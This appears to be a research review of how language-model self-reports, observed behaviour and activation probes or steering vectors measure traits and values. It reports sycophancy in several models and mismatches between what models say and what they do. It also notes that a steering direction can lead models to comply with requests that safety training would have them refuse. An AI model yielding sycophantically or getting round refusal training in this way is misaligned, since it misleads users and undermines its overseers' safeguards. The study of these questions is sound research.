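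A factor analysis grouped 100 of the statements into five traits: responsiveness (adapting to a request and engaging with it), deference, guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), boldness and verbosity. Each model then replied five times to each of 20 everyday requests, giving 2,500 replies in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits. Three language models rated all 2,500, except that each skipped replies from its own developer's models.

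The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
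| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18).

The models' self-ratings most clearly failed to match people's ratings on guardedness. People could see the differences between models on this trait, since their ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people placed it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations below average, but people placed it slightly above.

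Verbosity is a partial exception, though its interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), but was somewhat better at predicting how often it offered further help (0.35). The self-reports may therefore reflect a habit of adding unrequested material, which people notice as verbosity even when the reply is short. With five traits and 25 models, one correlation of 0.40 could also be due to chance.

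Self-reports of responsiveness correlated much more strongly with ratings by model judges (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). Part of the difference may come from noise, because the judges rated 100 replies per model and people rated about 12. But correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with people only to 0.26. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation with the judges to 0.67. The judges and the self-reporting models may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like.

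The evidence for such a shared idea is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, with no correction for testing several traits, and, as described earlier, the data do not rule out a single factor behind all three measures. Still, a researcher who checked the responsiveness questionnaire only against model judges would conclude that it works well.

The model's answers were also inconsistent between the questionnaire's two formats, rating statements and scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.067. In the scenarios, the model picked which of four replies it would be most likely to give, so its ratings did not match even its own predictions of its behaviour.

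### Asking about a specific behaviour

Broad traits also predict single acts poorly in people. Their correlations with specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20, whereas people's stated intentions to do a specific thing correlate at about 0.47 with doing it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*, examines whether narrower questions also predict behaviour better in language models.

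The study uses the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's intention, attitude, and perceived social pressure and control over that act. A questionnaire item might be about whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item would be about whether it is cautious in general. The tasks were similar to those in the earlier study, and the respondents were 11 models, each run under 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt.

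For each task, the researchers asked about two policies, such as relying on one's own judgement and deferring to others when uncertain. They scored behaviour by how well it fitted each policy. Two policies under 27 settings gave 54 observations per model. They calculated a correlation within each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

When models answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, their answers to the narrow questions predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. The correlation averaged 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. Big Five scores had a correlation of no more than 0.07 with behaviour on any of these tasks, even in the same conversation.

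The researchers then moved the task to a new conversation with the same settings. The first two columns of numbers below give the correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last two show how well each kind of score matched between the two arrangements.

| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Match of self-reports | Match of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
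| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The self-report covers the model's attitude to the policy in the honesty task and its intention in the other tasks. After the separation, most of the relation between self-report and behaviour remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy.

Three models account for most of the honesty result. In separate conversations, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but no higher than 0.15 for seven others. Across all tasks, only Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, while the correlation for Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

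### Priming and common causes

One reason a model's answer may match its behaviour is that something lasting about the model, such as a preference it acquired in training, influences both. If so, the two should still agree when they occur in separate conversations.

The other is priming. If a model has just said it intends to trust its own judgement, that statement is in its context, and sticking to its first answer is a natural continuation. The question alone may have the same effect, because asking a model to evaluate a policy can act as a weak instruction to follow it. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of both the question and the answer.

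Priming seems to have affected the sycophancy scores. Several models almost never gave in to the user's opinion after answering questions about independent judgement, but the same models gave in 75 to 100 per cent of the time in a separate conversation. Testing them only straight after the questionnaire would have greatly understated their sycophancy.

The paper takes the last column of the table as evidence that sycophantic behaviour depends on the conversation, whereas implicit bias is fixed by training. But the column compares behaviour after a questionnaire with behaviour without one, so it shows only that the questionnaire changed how sycophantic the models were. Testing whether their sycophancy is also unstable without a questionnaire would require comparing two conversations that don't include one.

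The surviving correlations also need careful interpretation because of how the study uses policies. Suppose a model always rates independent judgement 5 and deferring 2, and keeps its first answer 90 per cent of the time. Its behaviour then fits the first policy 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent of the time. Over 54 observations the correlation is 1, although this shows only that the model rates independence higher and usually acts independently. If it deferred 90 per cent of the time instead, the correlation would be −1.

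Many of the correlations for individual models are extreme, possibly because a model's disposition is fixed across its 54 runs but can favour one policy over the other in both self-reports and behaviour. If so, the average correlation is closer to a count of the models whose behaviour matches their self-reports than to a measure of how precisely self-reports track behaviour.

The researchers checked for this by correlating the difference between a model's two ratings under each setting with the difference in behaviour. In the shared conversation, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for risk-taking but fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy. The check does not work for honesty, the task that provides the best evidence for a common cause, because its two policies (matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable) are not opposites.

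The negative correlations for implicit bias have a similar explanation. The researchers compare the models to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. But the correlation would also be negative if models simply endorsed unbiased sorting and made stereotyped associations anyway. In either case, the models' stated intentions are a poor guide to their associations, even when a new conversation is started.

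Giving the models personas did not restore the lost agreement. With 30 detailed characters in place of the different settings, self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75 per cent of the combinations of model and task. But when self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, the correlation between them rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lost a positive correlation regained one.

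### Advice and values

Taubenfeld and colleagues matched questions to behaviour even more closely. They reworded 155 questionnaire statements as claims about the advice a model gives, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." They then compared 25 models' agreement with each statement to the advice those models gave in scenarios based on it.

Many scenarios have an answer that most people prefer whatever their general outlook. In one, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland without having checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged it said to wait, but Grok 4 said to book. A model that accurately reports favouring caution might still give bold advice when caution is clearly wrong. The researchers therefore used only scenarios in which fewer than seven of the ten people agreed on the answer.

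Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models often did not show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with advice that followed it, and for several traits the relation was negative. These comparisons are better evidence than the absolute scores, because a rating on a seven-point scale and a choice rate have no common unit. On impulsiveness, for example, every model rated itself below the midpoint of 4, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

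Studies of Schwartz's ten values find a weak relation between questionnaire answers and behaviour. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write actions expressing each value. Ten models and 47 people chose among four actions at a time and also completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices across the ten values was 0.32 for the models, slightly below the 0.41 for the people.

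The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. No questionnaire could have predicted which models would act more on benevolence, because the models hardly differed. The average choices of people and models also correlated at 0.99, which suggests that many choices depended on which action was sensible advice. If so, the 0.32 partly reflects how attractive the actions for each value were.

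In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used 104 real requests, each with five prepared replies, and calculated the probability that each of eight open models would write each reply. This method used no multiple-choice questions or judges. Earlier research had linked the replies to values and traits by asking 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability of the replies linked to it.

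Two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. Rankings based on reply probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. For the Big Five, the two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.77, but with the reply probabilities at only 0.26 and 0.11. In people, questionnaire profiles did help predict which of the replies they would identify with, so the two methods are related to some extent.

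Reply probabilities are an imperfect measure of values because a model gives short, ordinary sentences a higher probability than long or unusual ones, whatever values they express. The replies linked to power and those linked to benevolence come from partly different requests, so differences in wording can change the ranking. Song and colleagues found that the gap remained when they adjusted for length, but this adjustment does not account for how ordinary the wording is. Comparing only replies to the same request would be a better test.

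### Which explanations survive

Self-reports failed to match behaviour even when Contreras used statements describing things language models do, so borrowing traits from human psychology is not the only cause of the gap. But Contreras derived the five traits from how models answer questions, and the models' behaviour may vary along different dimensions. Responsiveness, for instance, combines statements from 11 of the questionnaire's 12 topics, so it may reflect little more than a general claim to be a good assistant.

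Taubenfeld and colleagues close most of this gap by testing statements one by one. Three people checked whether each scenario was a fair test of its statement and rejected 8 per cent of the scenarios. They rejected 87 per cent of those that the researchers had secretly paired with the wrong statements. Self-reports failed to predict advice even where the checkers agreed that the statement and the scenario concerned the same thing.

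The breadth of the traits matters more and could explain much of Han and colleagues' result, since even in people, a correlation of 0.20 between a Big Five trait and behaviour on a single task would be respectable. Within one conversation, the narrow questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* matched behaviour far better than the Big Five did. But they did not predict sycophancy in a new conversation, so more specific questions are not enough. Breadth is also a weak explanation for Contreras's result, because an average over 20 requests should be easier to predict than a single act.

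Noisy behavioural scores can hide a real relation with self-reports, and Contreras's human ratings were noisy. Correcting for the noise raises the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings from 0.09 to only about 0.15, and most of that comes from verbosity. Noise cannot explain the poor match for guardedness, where the ratings were most reliable and the correlation was negative. It could still explain the result for deference, where people and judges barely agreed.

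None of these studies has enough models to rule out a weak relation. Contreras estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and that detecting one of 0.20 would take about 190, even if they were all independent. The models may also differ too little for a relation to show. All 25 rated their own deference below 2 on the five-point scale, which left little variation to compare with behaviour.

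The pattern between models may also differ from the pattern within a single model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that Big Five scores did not predict behaviour within models, but that models that rated themselves more neurotic took fewer risks on average. However, the study covered only 11 models, and another of its eight comparisons between models was significant in the opposite direction to the one expected. The result justifies a larger study but is not yet evidence that the questionnaire works.

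The remaining explanation is that training shapes how a model describes itself and how it acts through partly separate processes. The persona experiments support this, because an instruction that reliably changed self-descriptions had little effect on behaviour. The mismatch does not seem to arise because models misunderstand which actions express a value. When Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the action that expressed a given value, the models were right 88.7 per cent of the time.

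Song and colleagues' results suggest one reason questionnaire answers may not match behaviour. Models can usually tell which trait a standard questionnaire item measures, but in this study they almost never could from a realistic request and reply. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, so that "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps conversations going after others have run out of things to say. On the Big Five Inventory, the share of variation in a model's ratings that the traits explained fell from 49 to 24 per cent, with about 9 per cent expected by chance. Much of the consistency in the original answers therefore seems to come from recognising the trait. The effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and could be due to chance.

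They also compared four pairs of models before and after training to follow instructions. The training changed both the questionnaire scores and the reply probabilities, but different values rose on the two measures. The changes in reply probabilities were similar across the four pairs, so they were not random. They might still reflect a change in writing style, since trained models favour certain kinds of sentence.

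Contreras's rating statements and scenarios both asked models about themselves, but the two sets of answers ranked the models in unrelated orders. A simple division between describing and acting does not explain this result. The important difference may be between rating a general statement and choosing a response to a concrete situation. If so, the scenario answers should predict behaviour better than the statement ratings do. Contreras did not report that comparison, but the published data include the scenario answers and human ratings needed to make it.

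## How a trait is read from a model's activations

Researchers find a probe's direction in activation space using prompts, questionnaires, judges or labelled texts, and the method effects of these can carry over into the probe. A probe score may therefore not settle disagreements between questionnaires and behaviour, even though it requires no self-description from the model and no judge to rate what it writes.

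### From contrasting replies to a score

The usual method starts with opposing instructions. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used Claude Haiku 3.5 to generate five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair encouraged a trait such as empathy and the other discouraged it. A small Llama model answered a set of questions under these prompts, producing 400 replies. Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The study kept replies to encouraging prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to discouraging prompts only if they scored below 50.

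At each layer, every token of a reply has its own activation. The researcher averages these over the reply, then averages the replies in each group. The direction v is the difference between the two group averages:

v = average of h(x) over D⁺ − average of h(x) over D⁻

Here h(x) is the averaged activation of reply x, D⁺ is the set of replies that express the trait and D⁻ is the set that do not. The score of a new activation h is its projection onto v:

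score = (h · v) / |v|

where |v| is the length of v. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and the researcher has two honest and two dishonest replies. The honest ones average (5, 6) and the dishonest ones (2, 2), so v is (3, 4) and its length is 5.

| Reply | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Honest | (6, 7) | 9.2 |
| Dishonest | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Dishonest | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
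| New reply | (4, 3) | 4.8 |

The honest and dishonest group averages score 7.8 and 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. The new reply scores 4.8, slightly on the dishonest side. An activation of (8, 0) would also score 4.8, because differences at right angles to v don't change the score.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and most of their variation has little to do with character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for several hundred roles a model can play. The main dimensions of these roles accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary replies. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies, and some of it can affect a trait score.

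The researcher also has to choose which tokens to use. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three options: averaging over the prompt, averaging over the reply, or taking the last token of the prompt. The last option measures the model's state before it writes anything, while an average over the reply also reflects the words it generated.

The choice of layer varies even more. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used layer 8 because adding a direction there changed the model's choices most cleanly. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) used layer 16, the middle layer, by convention. A third team used layer 30, which was the best for predicting which values human-labelled texts expressed. The best layer for reading a trait may therefore not be the best one for changing it.

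### Learning from labelled text

The team that used layer 30 built a different kind of probe. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, combined three collections of text annotated with Schwartz's ten values. They ran the texts through a model, took the activation h of the last token, and trained a linear classifier to predict the annotations:

s = Wh + b

The vector s contains one score for each value. Training fits the weights W and constants b to the labels, instead of subtracting one average from another. On texts with yes-or-no labels, the probes had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84.

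Contrasting prompts depend on how well the model can act a part. Labelled texts avoid this problem, but a classifier trained on them learns to recognise what a text expresses, regardless of who wrote it. A difference of means computed from a model's own replies is at least based on the model's own behaviour.

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used finer labels. GPT-4o rated every word in a set of short texts from 0 to 6 for how strongly it evoked a value such as equality or curiosity, and the probe learned to predict these ratings from the activations.

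### Persona vectors and value vectors

Chen and co-authors gave the difference-of-means approach the name "persona vectors" in 2025. As Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe that work, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language, and Chen's team demonstrated it on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. The same vector can be used to measure a trait or to change it. To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple α of the vector to its activations as it writes:

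h → h + αv

Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if a judge scored it at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering raised the score by no more than 10 points. All nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering most affected traits the models did not normally show, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

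The usual method failed for one trait because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, which left D⁺ empty. Zeng and colleagues had to use a vector from a version of the model with further training. An auditor would have the same problem with any model trained to refuse such roles, so the usual method may fail for the traits that matter most to safety.

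*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for Schwartz's ten values from replies to 26,334 real user requests. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used a 20-value version of Schwartz's theory and about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer.

### Default values and prompted values

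For each value, Han and colleagues made a default vector from the model's replies to requests without special instructions, and a prompted vector from its replies when instructed to prioritise the value. In both cases, GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers subtracted one group's average activations from the other's.

The two vectors for a value pointed partly in the same direction. To find out what else each contained, the researchers removed from each vector its projection onto the other, then steered Qwen2.5-7B with the remainder. The table shows the average change in the steered value across five languages. The model answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire either on its six-point scale or in its own words, and a judge scored the free answers from 0 to 10.

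| Vector added | Change in ratings | Change in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The remainder of the prompted vector was much more effective than that of the default vector on the rating scale, but hardly more effective in free answers. This suggests that the prompted vector's remainder contains something that affects how models complete a questionnaire.

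The difference between a value's prompted vector and its default vector could partly reflect a general readiness to follow instructions. When Han and colleagues subtracted each default vector from the prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Steering models with the average of these differences made them more compliant with instructions unrelated to the ten values, including some that safety training would normally lead them to refuse.

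Suppose a layer has two dimensions, with the horizontal axis measuring how much a model favours tradition and the vertical axis measuring how closely it follows instructions. The default direction is (1, 0) and the prompted direction is (1, 1). A reply at (0, 2) shows no preference for tradition, so it scores 0 on the default direction, but it scores 1.4 on the prompted one. A probe made from persona prompts could therefore give a higher score for tradition when the model is only following instructions more closely.

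Default vectors also have confounds. Replies that express achievement will more often answer questions about careers or exams, so the difference of means may include the topic as well as the value. Averaging over thousands of requests removes accidental differences between them, but not the effect of a topic that regularly accompanies a value.

### Steering concrete and abstract judgements

Zhang and colleagues used their value probes to steer six open models in three tasks: judging whether an abstract passage was relevant to a value, judging whether a description of an event was relevant to it, and choosing between two actions. Steering changed judgements of events and choices of action in the expected direction, but on average it did not change judgements of abstract passages. They suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors in the model.

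However, Zhang and colleagues had removed events and choices on which the model's answer was already nearly certain, and had kept such cases among the abstract passages. They acknowledge that nearly certain answers resist steering. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "relevant", a probability of 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent, but 99 per cent rises only to 99.6 and 1 per cent only to 2.7. With half the passages at each extreme, the average would rise from 50 to about 51 per cent. The same amount of steering could therefore have a large effect on concrete judgements and almost none on abstract ones. Until someone repeats the test on abstract passages about which the models are unsure, the result is weak evidence that models store abstract values differently.

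### No natural zero or unit

The score of 4.8 in the first example does not mean that the new reply is fairly honest, because raw scores also depend on the offset and scale of the activations. Adding 10 to both coordinates of every activation would leave v unchanged but raise every score by 14, and doubling every activation would double every score. Offset and scale differ between models and between layers of one model, so raw scores of 4.8 in one model and 48 in another do not show which model is more honest.

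Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) met this problem in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* when they searched for the best steering strength, which in some layers could be tens of thousands of raw units. They instead measured from the midpoint between the two group averages and used half the distance between those averages as the unit. On this scale, the average honest reply in the example scores +1, the average dishonest one −1 and the new reply −0.2.

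Such units make layers and models easier to compare, but they depend on how the model behaved under the contrasting prompts. Suppose two models have the same raw scale and their ordinary replies both score 6. Model A follows both prompts fully, so its honest and dishonest averages are 8 and 2. Model B follows the dishonest prompt only partly, so its averages are 8 and 4. The ordinary replies then score +0.33 for model A and 0 for model B, although the two are equally honest. Because the models responded differently to the prompts, their scores have different intercepts and loadings, so scalar invariance fails.

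Other ways of setting the scale have similar limits. Lu and colleagues located the default assistant within the range of all the roles they had extracted, and found it 3 per cent of the way from one end of the main dimension. A more extreme set of roles would have changed that figure. Liscio and colleagues standardised each value's score against their training texts, then subtracted the score of the opposite value. Without steering, all three models scored higher on universalism than on power. Zero on each scale is the average for the training texts, so this difference depends partly on how often those texts express each value. Changes over a conversation are easier to interpret, because subtracting one turn's score from another's cancels out the zero point.

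### Mentioning a value and holding it

A probe for tradition may give a high score to a reply that argues against tradition, because the reply has to talk about it. The risk is greatest for the *BACH-V* probes, because GPT-4o rated words by how strongly they brought a value to mind. In one passage about patriotism, it gave the top rating of 6 to the word "patriotism", which someone who rejects patriotism would also use.

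The probes detected more than the value's name. Zhang and colleagues trained them on abstract passages, and the probes also gave higher scores to stories and explanations of decisions that involved the matching value. A story about children deciphering a diary, for example, can imply curiosity without using the word. But a model can recognise curiosity in a story by understanding the story, without being curious itself.

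The same problem affects Liscio and colleagues' study of conversations. When a simulated user argued for a value, the assistant's score usually moved towards that value, which the researchers interpret as the assistant following the user. But they scored each turn by running the whole conversation through the model again, and the last token's activation can carry information from everything before it, including the user's words. The score might also have risen if the assistant had politely disagreed.

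Research on simpler facts shows how to check whether a probe detects more than what a text mentions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about objects that people move between boxes. One set of probes has to identify every object the text mentions, and another has to identify the objects now in a particular box. A value probe could be tested similarly on texts that endorse tradition and texts that discuss it at equal length but reject it. If both kinds get high scores, the probe is detecting the topic of tradition rather than endorsement of it.

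Removing the value's name from the training texts also helps. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for emotions from stories in which characters felt them. The model writing the stories was not allowed to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. This rule is hard to enforce. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reused the instructions and had to discard 493 of 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion. That study also sets a useful baseline, a direction made only from the fixed vectors that represent the emotion words. If this direction sorted new stories as well as the probe does, word associations would be enough to explain the probe's success.

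### Probes that copy the questionnaire

Blas and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining activations for personality traits. They used 1,000 first-person statements per trait, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. In one version, they asked the model whether a statement described it and filled in the answer, "Yes" or "No". In the other, they used the statement itself as the model's reply.

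Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no activations separated new examples perfectly in every model, layer and trait, while those trained on the statements did so in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The researchers attribute the perfect scores to the words "Yes" and "No". If a probe distinguishes these words, its results will match those of a yes-or-no questionnaire whether or not it has found a trait.

Steering showed the weakness of five directions derived from yes-or-no answers. On a multiple-choice questionnaire, each had the strongest effect in 19 to 29 per cent of comparisons, counting ties, but on open-ended questions none did so in more than about 2 per cent. The direction derived from the statements had the strongest effect in 90 per cent of the open-ended comparisons, but that figure is probably too high because the classifier that scored the answers was trained on the same statements.

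Persona prompts can create the same circularity. *PERSONA* (2026) steered models with vectors for traits such as "outgoing" and checked the results with the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Extraversion scores rose, but a vector extracted from a model told to act outgoing will naturally raise its agreement with statements about being outgoing. Han and colleagues chose their layer and steering strength by the effect on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, so that choice partly explains their gains on the questionnaire. Their other tests are better evidence. In text-based games, for instance, steering towards power increased power-seeking and steering towards benevolence reduced it.

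Behavioural examples have method effects too. Liu and colleagues built two directions for each of 20 behavioural patterns, one from the answers a model might give in a situation and one from the reasons for those answers. The two directions for a pattern had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. In one scenario, a model had to decide what to do with six bags of groceries, and steering with either direction made it leave them unpacked. The model said it preferred to be spontaneous and flexible when steered with the direction from reasons, but said it wasn't in the mood when steered with the direction from answers. If a test had recorded only the choice, the two directions would have appeared to measure the same trait.

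### What held-out tests and steering can settle

If a probe is accurate on examples it has not seen, it has not merely memorised its training set. But if the new examples share a confound with the old ones, as they did with "Yes" and "No", the probe can score perfectly without detecting the trait. A more demanding test uses a different kind of example. Han and colleagues' vectors, extracted from English, also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they don't depend on particular English words. They could still depend on the topic of the examples, which translation doesn't change.

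Steering adds causal evidence. If adding a direction makes a model's replies more honest, the direction affects something that influences honest replies. Researchers cannot conclude that it is the model's own honesty direction, because many others may have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove this for small changes, where the output responds to steering approximately in proportion. Let J be the matrix that converts a change in activations into a change in output. If Jv₀ = 0, then

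J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. The two can still disagree as probes. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two coordinates. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same steering effect. Multiplying each direction by activations of (2, 1) and (3, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the first direction, but 7 and 3 for the second. The ranking of the two replies reverses, and no steering experiment at that layer could show which one is right.

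Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared directions obtained by two methods in two models. The directions had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, yet their effects on the text differed only slightly for all five traits. This small difference is convincing evidence of equivalence only where steering clearly changed the text, since two directions that had no effect would also look equivalent.

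A probe can also work well while reading something the model does not use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components contributed to a probe's score and which to the model's output. Switching off the components that contributed only to the score made it collapse but rarely changed the output. Switching off those that contributed only to the output changed the output every time and barely affected the score. Such a probe might still predict behaviour, but only while the two sets of components vary together.

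Abootorabi and colleagues tested value directions by their steering effects and by whether the similarities between them matched Schwartz's circle of values. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart on the circle, the predicted similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between their values, which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between difference-of-means directions had a rank correlation of 0.46 with these predictions, and a refined version of the method reached 0.51. In the version trained to follow instructions, the correlations were lower, at 0.24 and 0.33. Directions optimised to produce the desired answers steered the target value about as well, but the correlations between their similarities and the predictions were between −0.06 and 0.12.

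This test can detect directions that steer the model through a shortcut, which a steering test alone would miss. It does not show what the model values, because the circle describes how human values relate to one another, and a model could learn those relations from text without favouring any of the values.

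## How well activation scores match answers and behaviour

If a questionnaire and a probe measure the same state in a model, the model's questionnaire ratings should rise and fall with its probe scores. The best available test, which covered four emotional states, found only a weak relation. Steering experiments show larger effects, but steering along a direction that changes a model's answers often doesn't change its choices.

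### Ratings and probes in conversation

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Sixty were about everyday matters such as moving house, and 40 were about situations likely to bring out a particular state. The researchers used replies to opposing system prompts to build probes for wellbeing (happy or sad), interest (interested or bored), focus (focused or distracted) and impulsivity (impulsive or planning).

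After every turn, they asked the model to rate on a scale from 0 to 9, for example, how happy it was at that moment. They then removed the question and answer so that neither could affect later turns. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.5, 6 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.2, its rating is 2.5 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 5.7.

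The researchers read each probe before and after the question asking the model for a rating. The earlier reading, averaged over the reply the model had just written, measures the state that the rating should ideally describe. The later reading comes from the token where the model starts its answer. They also took a reading at the same position in the model's next ordinary reply, when the user continued the conversation instead of asking for a rating.

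The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one. The figures are averages over the eight models, adjusted for trends over the conversation.

| State | Before the question | After the question | Next ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

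Eight models and four states make 32 cases. Before the question, probe scores had a significant positive association with ratings in 13 cases, where they explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variance in ratings. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 cases, and the average was 13.6 per cent. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.37. Both averages are inflated because they exclude the other cases, and over all 32 they fall to 1.0 and 8.4 per cent.

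Between the first and tenth turns of the conversations, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the matching probe scores fell. Both measures rose only for impulsivity.

The probes passed two checks, which makes it less likely that bad probes explain the weak relation. When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model in opposite directions along a probe, a judge picked the reply that was meant to sound happier, or more focused, 63 to 97 per cent of the time. When they told models to reply in, say, the happiest or the saddest way possible, the probe scores differed in the right direction in all 32 cases, significantly in 31. The probes therefore seem to detect the emotion a reply expresses, but the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether they detect anything more.

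They also point out that the later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting that the model is about to write a high number. If so, even 13.6 per cent overstates how well the rating reflects a state.

### A question that changes the state

The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the model's last reply moved it just as far, so the question's emotional content does not explain the shift. The cause may be the format, since the model is about to write a single digit rather than an ordinary reply such as advice on moving house.

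The shift also differed between conversations, which changed their ranking. Probe scores at the starts of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between scores at the answer to the rating question and at the next ordinary reply was 0.12. The later reading is therefore a poor guide to which conversations had the happier replies.

Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply barely helped. The association with the earlier reading did not exceed 0.11 for any state.

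Anyone who compares questionnaires with activations should therefore read the probe before asking the question, and also in a copy of the conversation that leaves the question out, which serves as a control. A researcher who reads the probe only during the answer would find better agreement between the probe and the rating, and could mistake it for evidence that the rating describes the model's state before the question.

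### Four ratings and four probes

Weak agreement between a rating and its own probe is a failure of convergent validity. Discriminant validity was no better. A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 cases, and matching ratings to probes at random within each model would produce about 8 such cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.10 with the wellbeing probe and 0.77 with the interest probe. The probes' similarity to one another explained little of this pattern.

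Campbell and Fiske's hardest criterion is that two measures of one trait should agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. The association between a rating and the score from its own probe after the question averages about 0.20 over the four states, while ratings of different states correlate 0.23. The two figures are calculated slightly differently, but the criterion is clearly not met. For instance, ratings of interest and focus correlate 0.44, while the corresponding probe scores before the question correlate −0.02.

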